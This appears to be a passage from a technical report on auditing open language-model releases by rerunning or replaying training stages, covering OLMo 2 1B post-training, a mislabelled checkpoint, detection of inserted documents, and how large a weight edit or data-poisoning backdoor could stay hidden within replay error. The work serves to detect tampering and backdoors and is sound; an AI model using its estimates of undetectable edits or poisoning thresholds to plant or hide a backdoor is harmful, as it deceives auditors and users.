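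### What an auditor can conclude from a rerun

A rerun of similar quality is good evidence that the published recipe works. If a publisher had secretly used much better or far more data, a model trained from the declared material should score noticeably worse. The sensitivity of this test depends on how much runs of the same recipe normally vary. With Chang and colleagues' limit of z = 2, a rerun could differ from the released average by up to 0.029 in held-out loss, or 1.3 percentage points on the benchmarks, and still pass, so an undeclared change with a smaller effect would go unnoticed.

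The same evidence is a very weak check on the particular weights in the published file. Someone could alter the released model's response to a rare phrase without changing its average scores. Comparing the weights with the rerun's would not reveal the alteration either. If it moved the published weights by 1 percent of their length, at right angles to the existing difference, their distance from the rerun would rise from 1.34 to 1.34004.

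An auditor also cannot treat a difference in behavior as proof of tampering, because ordinary variation between runs may fully explain why a released model gives a suspicious answer and its rerun does not. When a DataDecide model failed to refuse a jailbreak at least nine times in ten, a model trained on the same data mix from another seed did so only 60.9 percent of the time.

Several reruns would allow a stronger test. The auditor would choose one behavior in advance, such as how often a model recommends a certain company, and measure it in the released model and in n reruns. If the released model is an honest product of the recipe, and the change of hardware has no effect on the behavior, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest rate. The chance that the released model comes first is then

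1 / (n + 1)

With 19 reruns, that chance is 5 percent. The reruns don't need to share the original's seed, since using the same seed makes so little difference to the result. If the auditor trusts the publisher's own runs from other seeds, those could replace some of the reruns. For a 1B DataDecide model, 19 new runs would take about 14,000 H200-hours and would test only the behavior the auditor had thought to measure.

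## Repeating a single stage of a released run

The full reruns of DataDecide and Pythia models ended far from the published weights, largely because small differences grew quickly in the first few thousand steps. An auditor who repeats only a late stage skips that period by starting from the publisher's own checkpoint. Two groups did this with OLMo 2 1B in 2026. Chang and colleagues repeated its post-training and found that users who follow Ai2's records start from the wrong file. Banaei and colleagues repeated its mid-training with some of the documents replaced, which shows how well an auditor might detect training data that a publisher had not declared.

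### Repeating the post-training

Ai2 turned OLMo 2 1B into a chatbot in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to favor the better one. Two stages of reinforcement learning follow. Chang and colleagues planned to use SFT and DPO on their DataDecide models, so they first tested whether they could reproduce Ai2's results. They ran Ai2's published commands unchanged, on 866,138 conversations and 378,301 preference pairs. They used Ai2's seeds, which determine only the order of the examples in these stages, and trained a second model with different seeds for comparison.

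They set two criteria in advance. On each of seven sets of prompts, their model's refusal rate had to be within 3 percentage points of Ai2's. The two models also had to comply with much the same harmful prompts. Over 4,452 of these prompts, the correlation between their model and Ai2's could be at most 0.05 lower than the correlation between their own two seeds.

The first attempt started from the main file, which is the default download. All seven refusal rates passed, but the correlation with Ai2's model was only 0.811, compared with 0.933 between the two seeds. After SFT, the weights were a distance of 4,955 from Ai2's, while the two seeds were 42.6 apart.

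To get a sense of scale, suppose that the two distant models have the same norm and are at right angles throughout, as they nearly were in the parts that Chang and colleagues examined. The norm is then

4,955 / √2 ≈ 3,500

and 42.6 is about 1.2 percent of it. A change in the order of the examples could not explain a distance more than a hundred times as large. Ai2 must have started from other weights.

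### Finding the right starting file

The correct starting checkpoint was ingredient 3, the endpoint of Ai2's seed-42 mid-training run. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training from there, and later ran only DPO, starting from Ai2's published SFT model.

| Stage repeated | Starting weights | Distance from Ai2's result | Distance between comparison runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | main file | 4,955 | 42.6 (different seeds) |
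| SFT | ingredient 3 | 15.6 | 47.9 (different seeds) |
| DPO | Ai2's SFT model | 1.72 | 1.67 (same seed), 3.04 to 3.06 (different seeds) |

The SFT model trained from ingredient 3 was about a third as far from Ai2's as the models from the two seeds were from each other. The total distance its weights moved during SFT differed from Ai2's by only 0.013 percent. After DPO, the correlation with Ai2's model was 0.949, higher than the 0.922 between the models from the two seeds.

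This attempt started from the right file but failed the refusal-rate test, which the attempt from the wrong file had passed. An auditor who compared only refusal rates would therefore have accepted the wrong file. On WildJailbreak, one of the seven prompt sets, the new model refused 5.2 points less often than Ai2's. The test's 3-point limit was too strict, since Chang and colleagues' own two seeds differed by 5.6 points on the same prompts.

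Chang and colleagues had committed to stopping if the second attempt failed, but they went ahead with their main experiments and looked for the cause of the failure at the same time. Their reasons were sensible, because the weights matched well and the gap was within ordinary variation between seeds. Still, an auditor who makes exceptions after seeing a result will find it harder to convince others, so it would have been better to base the limit on that variation from the start.

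The DPO run from Ai2's SFT model had refusal rates within 1 point of Ai2's on all seven prompt sets, so the DPO stage itself reproduced well. Most of the 5.2-point gap came from the small difference between the two SFT models, a distance of 15.6, or less than half a percent of the estimated norm. When Chang and colleagues ran DPO on both models with the same seed, the refusal rates on WildJailbreak differed by 4.2 points.

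The DPO result is also one of the closest reported matches between a replay and a publisher's weights. Ai2 logged 2,905 DPO steps, according to Banaei and colleagues. Chang and colleagues repeated the stage and got a model at a distance of 1.72 from Ai2's, almost the same as the 1.67 between two of their own runs with identical seeds. Without bit-exact training, an auditor could hardly expect a closer match. The 1.67 comes from a single pair of runs, though. It is also more than half the distance that a different data order produces, so even here the replay error is not small compared with the change that an auditor might want to detect.

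This is the clearest case so far of intermediate checkpoints exposing an error about where a model came from. With only the main file and the finished chatbot, an auditor could have shown that the chatbot did not come from that file, but could not have explained the mismatch. The right parent was among the mid-training checkpoints, and the published SFT model let the auditor test SFT and DPO separately. An exact replay was unnecessary because using the wrong parent made a much larger difference than any honest variation.

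### A mislabelled file

Ai2's README and its model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, correctly identify ingredient 3 as the intended final model. The model card adds that Ai2 did not merge it with the other two runs. Ai2 then built its chatbot from ingredient 3, consistent with both documents. The error is in the main file, which should contain ingredient 3's weights but does not.

This looks much more like a mix-up than tampering. Someone who wanted to hide a change in the base model would probably alter the right weights slightly. Anyone can detect a replacement with unrelated weights by comparing two files, and Ai2 itself published the file needed for the comparison. The main file also seems to be an ordinary model, since the chatbot that Chang and colleagues built from it refused about as often as Ai2's.

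Even if there is an innocent explanation, it is still unclear what the main file is. It may come from a separate run on similar data. The correlation of 0.811 is closer to what Chang and colleagues found for DataDecide models from separate runs on the same data (0.767, before correcting for sampling noise) than for models that shared a base model (0.930). The repository had 627,150 downloads in the month before late August 2026, and most users probably downloaded this file.

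It is unclear whether Ai2 has corrected the error. According to the file list of its *OLMo-2-0425-1B* repository in April 2026, the weights had not changed since the original upload about eleven months earlier, and only the README had been updated. In late August, Ai2 still called the main file "the final checkpoint" in the model card. Chang and colleagues published their finding two months later, on October 27, so Ai2 may have responded since.

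Giving the hash of the starting file on each model card would have prevented the confusion. The card for the fine-tuned model, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* (2025), names the base model's repository as the starting point, but not which of its hundreds of checkpoints was used. A reader who follows the card will therefore load the main file. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* made a different mistake, describing the final 1B model as an average of the three mid-training runs, which is how Ai2 made the 7B model but not the 1B.

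Banaei and colleagues report that Ai2's logged SFT run started from a checkpoint that isn't public. The checkpoint was probably a private copy of ingredient 3, or something very close to it, since Chang and colleagues came within 15.6 of the result. Ai2 could settle this by publishing the checkpoint's hash.

### How close a repeat should come

To judge whether a distance of 15.6 is small, an auditor needs to compare it with both 47.9 and the distance that normally separates two repeats with the same seed. Chang and colleagues did not report the same-seed distance for SFT on OLMo 2 1B, but they repeated both post-training stages on a DataDecide model. Two of those runs with identical seeds and settings ended 6.40 apart, and runs with different seeds ended 34.3 apart. By that standard, their OLMo 2 model was somewhat further from Ai2's than rounding on a single system would explain. The difference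 in hardware and software may account for the rest.

The way the GPUs share the work makes a difference too. For the SFT stage, Chang and colleagues switched to a faster setting that changes which parts of the model and optimizer state each GPU stores. The training calculations are the same on paper, but the GPUs add the terms in a different order. Before adopting the new setting, the researchers required a test run to be no further from two earlier runs than 1.25 times the identical-seed distance:

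1.25 × 6.40 = 8.0

The test run barely passed, at 1.249 times that distance from one of them. Chang and colleagues then retrained all twelve of their models with the new setting. The new and old versions were 8.97 apart on average, and only two of the twelve pairs were within 8.0. But after the researchers corrected for sampling noise, the two versions' vulnerability to the same jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.9999.

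An auditor who had used 8.0 as the tolerance would have rejected ten honestly reported models out of twelve. That tolerance came from one pair of runs on one base model, and the distances were larger for the other two base models. It makes sense to repeat the stage several times on the model being audited, using the publisher's setting for dividing the work if it was recorded. When Chang and colleagues tried another setting, the loss was higher than in their earlier runs on 44 of 48 steps. If the auditor and publisher had used different settings, that gap could have been mistaken for a difference in the data.

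These repeats take little compute compared with the runs in the previous section. With the faster setting, both stages took about 30 H200-hours, or 4 percent of the time needed to pretrain a DataDecide model of similar size. An auditor with a limited budget could therefore run post-training several times.

### Repeating mid-training with other documents

The wrong starting file caused a very large difference in the weights. A publisher that trained on the declared data plus a small amount of other text would be harder to detect. Banaei and colleagues set up a case like this, in which they knew exactly which documents the model had seen.

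They started from Ai2's last pretraining checkpoint, with its optimizer state, and repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training in the order they had rebuilt from seed 42. At 24,081 of the 12.2 million positions in that order, they replaced Ai2's chunk with one containing their own text. The inserted documents totaled 67.3 million tokens, or 0.135 percent of the text. The control was Ai2's released seed-42 run, which used the original chunks at those positions and the same data everywhere else.

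The documents were mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia articles and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Banaei and colleagues grouped them by source and length, sorted each group by how well the pretraining checkpoint predicted each document, and paired adjacent documents. For each of the 7,814 pairs, a coin flip decided which document to insert and which to hold out. The main results concern 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and neither document was already in the training data. To exclude documents already in the training data, they searched 8.3 TiB of Ai2's data for shared passages of at least 40 words and replaced 156 documents that overlapped.

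For each document d, they compared the average log-probability per token in the two models:

gain(d) = L_rerun(d) − L_Ai2(d)

The effect of training on a document is then the average, over all pairs, of

gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)

Suppose an inserted paper gains 0.045 nats per token and its partner gains 0.023. Training on the paper explains about 0.022 of the gain, and the other 0.023 comes from something that affected both papers. Without the partner, a researcher would have attributed the whole gain to training on the paper.

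On average, the effect was 0.0221 nats per token, so the model gave each correct token about 2.2 percent more probability. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. If the sign of each pair's difference were random, an average this large would be 40 standard deviations from zero, so chance can't explain it.

### One document or a dozen

The effect is clear on average but varies so much from pair to pair (standard deviation 0.0309) that individual documents are hard to identify. When Banaei and colleagues set the threshold to falsely flag 1 percent of held-out documents, they detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 percent of flagged documents would be false alarms.

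Better statistics improve detection somewhat. Dividing each document's gain by an estimate of its noise raised the detection rate to 8.8 percent, and also setting a separate threshold for each group of documents raised it to 31.4 percent. Short StackExchange posts were much easier to detect than full arXiv papers. With separate thresholds, even the simple measure found 52 percent of the posts, but only 5.5 percent of the papers.

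Averaging over several documents works far better. The number of pairs needed depends on the mean effect divided by its standard deviation, which is 0.0221/0.0309, or about 0.71. For a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection, the usual approximation gives

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

so 13 matched pairs are enough. Banaei and colleagues also drew sets of 13 pairs at random from their results, and 81 percent of the sets passed the test.

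An auditor would make the same comparison with the roles reversed, treating the publisher's model as the one that may have seen extra text and their own rerun of the declared recipe as the control. Because a control with exactly the same random choices is hard to obtain, Banaei and colleagues also tried two weaker controls.

| Model used as the control | Single documents found, at 1% false alarms | Matched pairs needed |
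|---|---|---|
| Ai2's run with the same seed | 3.8% | 13 |
| Ai2's run with another seed | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint before mid-training | 1.3% | 87 |

Changing the data order made little difference, so a rerun can be useless for comparing weights and still be a good control for comparing predictions. The last pretraining checkpoint was a much weaker control, but it requires no training, and 87 pairs is not many if the auditor suspects a large collection. However, Ai2's other run used the same data files as the control, so an auditor who had to replace missing data would probably get a less sensitive test.

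Repetition makes text easier to detect. Among arXiv papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. With eight copies, the researchers detected 79 percent of individual papers with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. That figure is rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

### How the trace fades

Across the 24 checkpoints, Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of each group of documents was close to zero before insertion, jumped at the next checkpoint and then faded. From the final weights alone, they would have concluded that the model forgot almost nothing, because documents inserted early in the stage showed about the same effect at the end as documents inserted late.

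| When the document was inserted | Effect at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

Documents seen early in training changed the model more because the learning rate was higher, but there was also more training afterwards to overwrite those changes. The two effects almost cancelled out, though they might not in a run with a different learning rate schedule.

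Unlike the final weights, the checkpoints show a document's trace when it is strongest, and roughly when the model was trained on it. For the earliest documents, the trace at its strongest is nearly five times its final size. An auditor who suspected that a publisher had added a certain collection could follow the collection's average gain from checkpoint to checkpoint, find the segment where it jumps, and replay that segment first.

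Closely spaced checkpoints help auditors because the effect of an insertion fades as training continues. Averaged over the stage, the effect fell to 68 percent of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. The true decline is probably larger, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 steps later on average, when some of the effect had already faded. With the 10,000-step spacing of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining checkpoints, an auditor could miss much of the effect, although it may fade at a different rate in pretraining.

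Post-training removed little of the remaining effect. Banaei and colleagues put both their model and Ai2's through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with the same data, order and seeds. The average effect fell to 70 percent of its earlier size after SFT, rose to 90 percent after DPO, and was 89 percent at the step that corresponds to Ai2's released chatbot. The effect for individual documents was less stable, with a correlation across pairs of only 0.32 between the effects before and after post-training. An auditor could therefore test a finished chatbot for a collection of undeclared documents, but would need a control that had been through the same post-training.

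### What this means for undeclared data

These results suggest that an auditor can detect a small amount of undeclared text without an exact replay if they can guess what kind of text it was. They need the suspected documents and a comparison set from the same source, both absent from the declared data. The measured effect can also be weaker if the documents are in a different format from the training text. When the model had trained on papers converted from LaTeX source, the effect on PDF versions of the same papers was only 35 percent as large.

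The comparison set is needed because documents that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more likely. The log-likelihood of held-out arXiv papers rose by 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 gain from training on a specific paper. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066. When the researchers compared 13 held-out arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9 percent of trials.

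This broad shift might also help an auditor look for an undeclared source without knowing the exact documents. If training on some arXiv papers makes a model better at predicting other arXiv papers, the auditor could compare how well the publisher's model and a rerun predict many kinds of text, and look for a kind that the publisher's model predicts unexpectedly well.

Before relying on this, an auditor would need to know how much of the shift came from the data. Banaei and colleagues never repeated the stage without inserting anything, so they could not separate the effect of the insertion as a whole from hardware noise. Their run also used fewer GPUs than Ai2's, and different code for attention and for calculating the loss. Any of these differences could have changed the model's predictions.

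The data is the more likely cause of most of the shift. ArXiv papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens and also showed the largest gain. Ai2's seed-42 and seed-42069 runs, which used 256 and 64 GPUs, differed by an average of only 0.0001 nats per token on text that was in neither run's training data. But both runs used Ai2's training software, so this is weak evidence about the effect of changing the code, and the gains on the smaller sources did not follow the amount of text inserted. Repeating the stage once on the researchers' own machines, with the data unchanged, would show how large the shift is without the insertions.

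The main estimate of 0.0221 is much less vulnerable to hardware noise. A coin flip chose the inserted document in each pair, so the noise should not systematically favor it over its partner.

However, the test has a lower limit, because thirteen pairs require thirteen suspected documents that really were in the training data. If a publisher had added only four ordinary documents, once each, the test would fail to detect them more than half the time, even if an auditor guessed all four. An edit made directly to the weights would leave no documents to test.

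## How large an edit could go unnoticed between checkpoints

A fully open release is a chain of files, and a declared operation should turn each file into the next. The operation may be a stretch of training, a handover to another stage, an average of several models or a change of format. If the starting file is right and an auditor who replays every operation gets exactly the next file each time, the final weights must be right too. But publishers leave out some of the files, and most replays match only approximately. An undeclared edit could therefore go unnoticed because the auditor has no file to compare against, or because the edit is smaller than the replay error.

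### Where an edit could sit

Most of the chain consists of training segments. Someone could change the weights or add undeclared text partway through a segment. To check for this, the auditor needs the checkpoints at both ends of the segment, the optimizer state from the earlier one, the data order and the code. The training log is too coarse to help much.

An edit could also change the optimizer state but not the weights. The stray gradient in Pythia's three weight-seed models was a change of this kind, though probably an accident. An auditor who compares only the weights would miss such a change, and the next segment would replay correctly from the altered state. It makes sense, then, to compare the optimizer state at the end of a segment too, if the publisher has released it. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Ai2's current checkpoints also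 record recent losses and gradient norms, which a replay should reproduce to within rounding.

The last file of one training stage should be the first file of the next. If both are public, comparing their hashes shows whether they are identical. The starting file for OLMo 2 1B's SFT is not public, but Chang and colleagues came close to Ai2's result by starting from that file's likely parent. So if someone altered the private copy before fine-tuning, the change was probably small, unless the fine-tuning happened to undo most of it.

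Averages and simple format conversions are easy to repeat, but conversions that reduce precision need more care. Many people run quantized models, which often store each weight in 4 to 8 bits. At 4 bits, rounding alone typically changes the weights by several percent of their norm, so a small edit is hard to detect from the distance between the original and the quantized file. Repeating the conversion is a much stronger test, because the same program with the same settings should normally produce the same bytes. The auditor needs to know the program's exact version and, for some methods, the sample text used to decide which weights need the most precision. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) presents a census of 198 repositories of quantized models and provides tools for repeating conversions with fixed versions of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running such models, and for locating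 where two files differ.

An edit made after the last checkpoint is the easiest to find, because an auditor only has to compare that checkpoint with the file people download. It can still go unnoticed if nobody makes the comparison. OLMo 2 1B's mismatched main file had been online for well over a year when Chang and colleagues published their finding.

### An edit spoils only its own segment

Suppose training raises a weight by 1 in each of four segments, starting from 0. Without any edits, the checkpoints would have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If someone adds 0.3 at the end of the second segment, the published values become 0, 1, 2.3, 3.3 and 4.3. A replay of the second segment starts from 1 and gives 2 instead of 2.3. Replays of the third and fourth segments start from the published 2.3 and 3.3, so their results match the published checkpoints.

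The same holds for a real model. With R for the declared training, δ for the edit, and rounding left out,

W₂ = R(W₁) + δ

W₃ = R(W₂),  W₄ = R(W₃)

Only the first equation contains δ. The original run and the replay both apply R to the same edited weights, so they agree from then on, whatever the size of the edit. Even if someone had swapped in a completely different model at the end of the second segment, the third segment would replay correctly.

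Successful replays of other segments are no evidence about a segment that nobody has replayed, so the chance that random sampling finds a single false segment is only proportional to the share of the run that the auditor replays. A full rerun from step 0 avoids this problem in principle, because it never loads the edited weights. But by the end, its rounding errors have grown large enough to hide the edit.

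An edit's effect may fade during later training, as did the traces of the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted. The effect of a direct change to the weights might fade faster or more slowly than that of a document. Still, a late edit has less subsequent training to overwrite it, so an auditor has good reason to include the last segments in any sample.

### Replay error and the size of an edit

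Let r(k) be the replay error after k steps, measured as a relative L2 distance. It depends on the model, the hardware, the learning rate and the point in the run where the segment starts. In a model with a billion weights, an edit will usually be almost at right angles to the rounding error. If the edit has relative length δ, the auditor then measures

d = √(r(k)² + δ²)

An edit the same size as the replay error increases the distance between the replayed and published weights by 41 percent. An edit half that size increases it by 12 percent, and one a tenth that size by only 0.5 percent.

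Whether the auditor would notice 12 percent depends on how much honest replays vary. The twelve pairs of chatbots that Chang and colleagues trained with two GPU settings ended 8.97 apart on average, and 10.31 apart at most. To push an average pair past that maximum, an edit would need a length of

√(10.31² − 8.97²) ≈ 5.1

or 57 percent of the replay error. For the four pairs built on one particular base model, the distances ranged only from 9.76 to 10.31, and an edit of about 20 percent of the replay error would have been enough. An auditor who calibrates on the model under audit can therefore do somewhat better, although four pairs are too few to fix a tolerance. Without such a calibration, distance alone cannot distinguish an edit smaller than r(k) from noise.

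It helps to translate these distances into numbers of weights. If a model has N weights of equal size, setting n of them to zero gives a relative distance of √(n/N). A distance d is then equivalent to erasing d²N weights:

| Relative distance | Equivalent number of erased weights, out of a billion |
|---|---|
| 0.019 | 361,000 |
| 0.0005 | 250 |
| 0.000032 | 1 |
| 0.0000025 | less than 1 |

The same distances could also come from a small change to every weight. For example, a distance of 0.019 could mean that every weight had changed by 1.9 percent.

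### One long segment or a hundred short ones

The first and last rows of that table are the distances Chang and colleagues measured between 1B runs with the same seed, after 100 steps and after one step. These distances can be used to illustrate roughly what closer checkpoints could achieve. Chang and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it applies only to the very start of training.

Suppose that a publisher releases only the checkpoints at steps 0 and 100. An edit could then be about 0.019 long without standing out. If the publisher releases all 101 checkpoints instead, each one-step segment has a tolerance of about 0.0000025, assuming that the one-step error stays constant. In the worst case, every segment contains an edit of that length and all the edits point in the same direction. Together they come to

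100 × 0.0000025 = 0.00025

which is 76 times smaller than 0.019.

The assumption of a constant error may well be wrong. Training usually starts with a very low learning rate that rises at each step, and larger updates can produce larger errors. If the one-step error rose in proportion to the step number, the total would be

0.0000025 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 0.0126

and the advantage would shrink from 76 times to 1.5 times. On the other hand, Adam is probably most sensitive to rounding at its very first update, so the error might rise less than this. Starting two runs from an identical checkpoint at step 99 and comparing them one step later would help to show which estimate is closer.

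The weights also have to be available in 32 bits. Rounding them to bfloat16 changes them by about 0.15 percent of their norm, or 600 times the one-step error. The auditor can round the replayed weights to bfloat16 too, which makes most of them match again, but any weight that rounds in the opposite direction differs by the full gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values.

### When closer spacing helps

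The benefit of closer spacing depends on how r(k) grows. Suppose that

r(k) = c · k^p

for some constants c and p. Dividing a k-step segment into n equal parts then gives a total tolerance of

n · c · (k/n)^p = n^(1−p) · c · k^p

| How r(k) grows | p | Total tolerance after dividing a segment into ten |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the number of steps | 2 | a tenth as large |
| In proportion to the number of steps | 1 | unchanged |
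| With the square root of the number of steps | 1/2 | 3.2 times as large |

Square-root growth would occur if each step added an independent rounding error that later training neither amplified nor reduced. The errors would then partly cancel over a long segment, but the sum of ten separate tolerances does not reflect this cancellation. Closer spacing reduces the total only if r(k) grows faster than linearly, as it does at the start of training, when small differences grow quickly.

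The total matters if someone makes many small edits in the same direction. Closer checkpoint spacing helps against a single edit whenever r(k) rises with k at all, because the edit must stay within the tolerance of one short segment.

An auditor who has replayed every segment can also look for a series of small edits directly. They subtract the replayed weights from the published ones in each segment and add up the differences. Independent rounding errors mostly cancel in this sum, while edits in a consistent direction do not. In the example with constant errors, the rounding errors would add up to only

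√100 × 0.0000025 = 0.000025

a tenth of the worst case. A systematic difference between the publisher's hardware and the auditor's would not cancel, so the auditor would have to measure that separately, for instance by replaying some segments on two types of GPU.

Published checkpoints are evidence only if someone tests them. Choi and colleagues faked a training record by placing the intermediate checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones. This replaced one suspicious jump with several small ones, and the loss on held-out text looked normal. But the fake checkpoints had not memorized the training data declared for their segments, and a test on 1 percent of the data detected them in a GPT-2 run. The result was the same for the 1B Pythia model.

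### The start, the middle and the end of a run

Early in a run, a replay between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can need a very large tolerance. By step 1,250, the two same-seed 150M models that Chang and colleagues trained were about 80 percent as far apart as models with different seeds. With that much error in the replay, a checker could hardly distinguish the publisher's model from an unrelated one. Pythia's extra checkpoints help, but they stop at step 512.

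A network's sensitivity to small changes seems to fall quickly after training starts. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, changed one slightly, and trained both with exactly the same data and no hardware noise. They compared the two trained models mainly by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. If both models have a loss of 0.1 and the loss halfway between them is 0.5, the barrier is at least 0.4.

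For a ResNet-20 image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5 percent of the way through. After the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to produce a barrier. If language models followed the same schedule, the most sensitive period would be about the first 700 steps for Pythia and the first 9,500 for OLMo 2 1B.

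A small image classifier is weak evidence for that, though. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay made training less stable, while larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made it more stable. Language-model training usually combines Adam and weight decay with large batches. The distance between their ResNet-20 copies also did not grow exponentially over training, so the rapid early growth in the 1B runs may not continue beyond the 100 steps measured.

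More pretraining doesn't always make a language model more stable, either. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo on math problems. An auditor therefore can't assume that r(k) falls steadily through a run.

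Distances are nevertheless much smaller for late stages with low learning rates. The learning rate in OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage peaks at only 0.0000025, and the repeat by Chang and colleagues ended at a relative distance of about 0.0005 from Ai2's weights, using the norm estimated earlier. This is almost 40 times less than the distance after the first 100 steps of pretraining, although the DPO stage has 29 times as many steps. For SFT, with a peak rate of 0.00003 and roughly 13,500 steps, the relative distance was about 0.0045. An edit of a given size would therefore be much easier to notice in these stages than near the start of pretraining.

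Most of a run lies between these extremes, where replay error has hardly been measured. Choi and colleagues replayed the 1st, 72nd and 143rd segments of the 70M Pythia model's training run. The 72nd appears to be the only mid-run segment of a released language model with a published replay error, so there seem to be no such measurements for released models with a billion or more weights. They show the distances in a chart without stating the numbers. They ran their experiments on four A40 GPUs, so the honest distances in the chart probably include little of the error that would come from an auditor using different hardware from the publisher.

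Full reruns cannot fill this gap. The distance between two reruns at step 35,000 includes all the differences that have accumulated since step 0, while a replay would start both runs from identical weights shortly before step 35,000.

Measuring r(k) in the middle of a run would take fairly little compute. At the speed of the 1B reruns by Chang and colleagues, 1,000 steps take about 11 H200-hours, so replaying an early, a middle and a late segment twice each would take about 64 H200-hours. Saving the weights after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps would show how quickly the error grows in each segment. The experiment would work even without the original optimizer state, because it only compares the two replays of each segment with each other, although restarting the optimizer could affect the result.

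### What distance cannot measure

An edit small enough to pass as replay error can still change how a model behaves. Chang and colleagues ran DPO on the same SFT model three times, changing only the data order. The final weights differed by about 3.05, less than 0.1 percent of their estimated norm. Yet one model refused 52.9 percent of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised harmful requests, and another refused 46.6 percent. On OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, the rates were 37.3 and 29.7 percent. A deliberate edit of the same size could presumably do more, because the editor could concentrate it on the weights that most affect behavior.

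Larger distances can also be harmless. For example, the two chatbots in each of the twelve pairs were vulnerable to almost exactly the same jailbreaks. In the fine-tuned language models that Kwok and colleagues studied, the distance between the weights had little or no correlation with the loss barrier. An auditor therefore can't use the distance to determine how dangerous an edit is.

Measuring the distance separately for each block of weights can make a concentrated edit easier to find. Suppose a model has 100 blocks of equal norm and the rounding error is spread evenly across them. If an edit to one block is a tenth as long as the total rounding error, it raises the overall distance by 0.5 percent but that block's distance by 41 percent. The auditor has to allow for some unedited blocks being unusually far off by chance, because there are so many comparisons.

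Undeclared data is harder to find in this way, because a small amount of text may be enough to cause harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, pretrained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest, so the required share of malicious text fell by roughly the same factor.

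Suppose 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each are enough. Together they contain 250,000 tokens, or 0.012 percent of the text in one of Pythia's 1,000-step segments. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested with replays was 1/32 of a segment, about 260 times as much. If the documents were shuffled through the whole Pythia run, they would average fewer than two per segment.

The effect of a document on the weights also depends on how well the model already predicts it. Suliman and colleagues replaced single examples in training batches and found that the error was larger when the model had a high loss on the original example. Such an example contributes more to the gradient, so a replay is more likely to reveal text the model predicted poorly than text it predicted well.

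If the malicious documents are part of the declared dataset, an exact replay won't reveal a problem, because it trains on the same documents and produces the same backdoor. The publisher may not know about the backdoor either, since much pretraining text comes from the web. The auditor has to inspect the data, and the result from Souly and colleagues suggests that keeping malicious text below a fixed percentage is not enough. The 250 documents in the example would account for one in 16 million of OLMo 2 1B's 4 trillion pretraining tokens.

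Open data is still very useful to an auditor who already suspects something. If the model behaves strangely after a certain phrase, anyone can search the training text for that phrase. Banaei and colleagues searched for overlapping passages and showed that this is practical even for a very large dataset.

### Repeated replays and behavioral tests

Repeating a replay makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Imagine the average result of many honest runs of the same segment, and let s be the typical distance of a single run from that average. The published checkpoint and a single replay each have an independent error of about s, so they are √2 · s, or 1.41s, apart. If the auditor averages n replays, their errors partly cancel, and the distance from the published checkpoint falls to

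s · √(1 + 1/n)

With ten replays this is 1.05s, a reduction of 26 percent. No number of replays can reduce it by more than 29 percent, because the published checkpoint comes from a single run whose noise the auditor cannot average out.

Repeated replays are more useful for measuring how much results vary when no one has edited the weights. They should be run on more than one type of GPU, and deterministic mode is no substitute for this. When Suliman and colleagues compared two types of GPU, the error for one image model was about ten times larger in deterministic mode than in ordinary training.

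Behavioral tests can reveal a harmful edit that is too small to stand out by distance. A replayed segment is a much better control for these tests than a full rerun. When Chang and colleagues repeated DPO from the same SFT model with the same seed, refusal rates differed by at most 1.6 percentage points across seven prompt sets. The two models' vulnerability to individual harmful prompts had a corrected correlation of 0.997, far higher than the correlation for jailbreaks on models from separate same-seed pretraining runs. A five-point gap in refusal rate after replaying such a stage would therefore need an explanation, whereas a similar gap after a full rerun could easily be ordinary variation.

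These tests can only find behavior that the auditor provokes. If a backdoor responds to one sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible triggers, and trying a million per second would take about four years. An auditor may be able to narrow the search, but a model that passes could still have a backdoor. A precise replay has a better chance of catching it, because the auditor can notice a change in the weights without knowing the trigger.

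The table gives a rough judgment of how likely an auditor is to detect an edit in each place, assuming the auditor makes the relevant comparison. For training segments, detection also depends on whether the auditor checks the edited segment.

| Location of the edit | Record that could expose it | Likelihood of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Segment near the start of pretraining | both checkpoints, optimizer state, data order and code | low with 1,000-step spacing, potentially high with one-step spacing |
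| Segment in the middle of pretraining | the same | unknown for large models, because nobody seems to have published r(k) |
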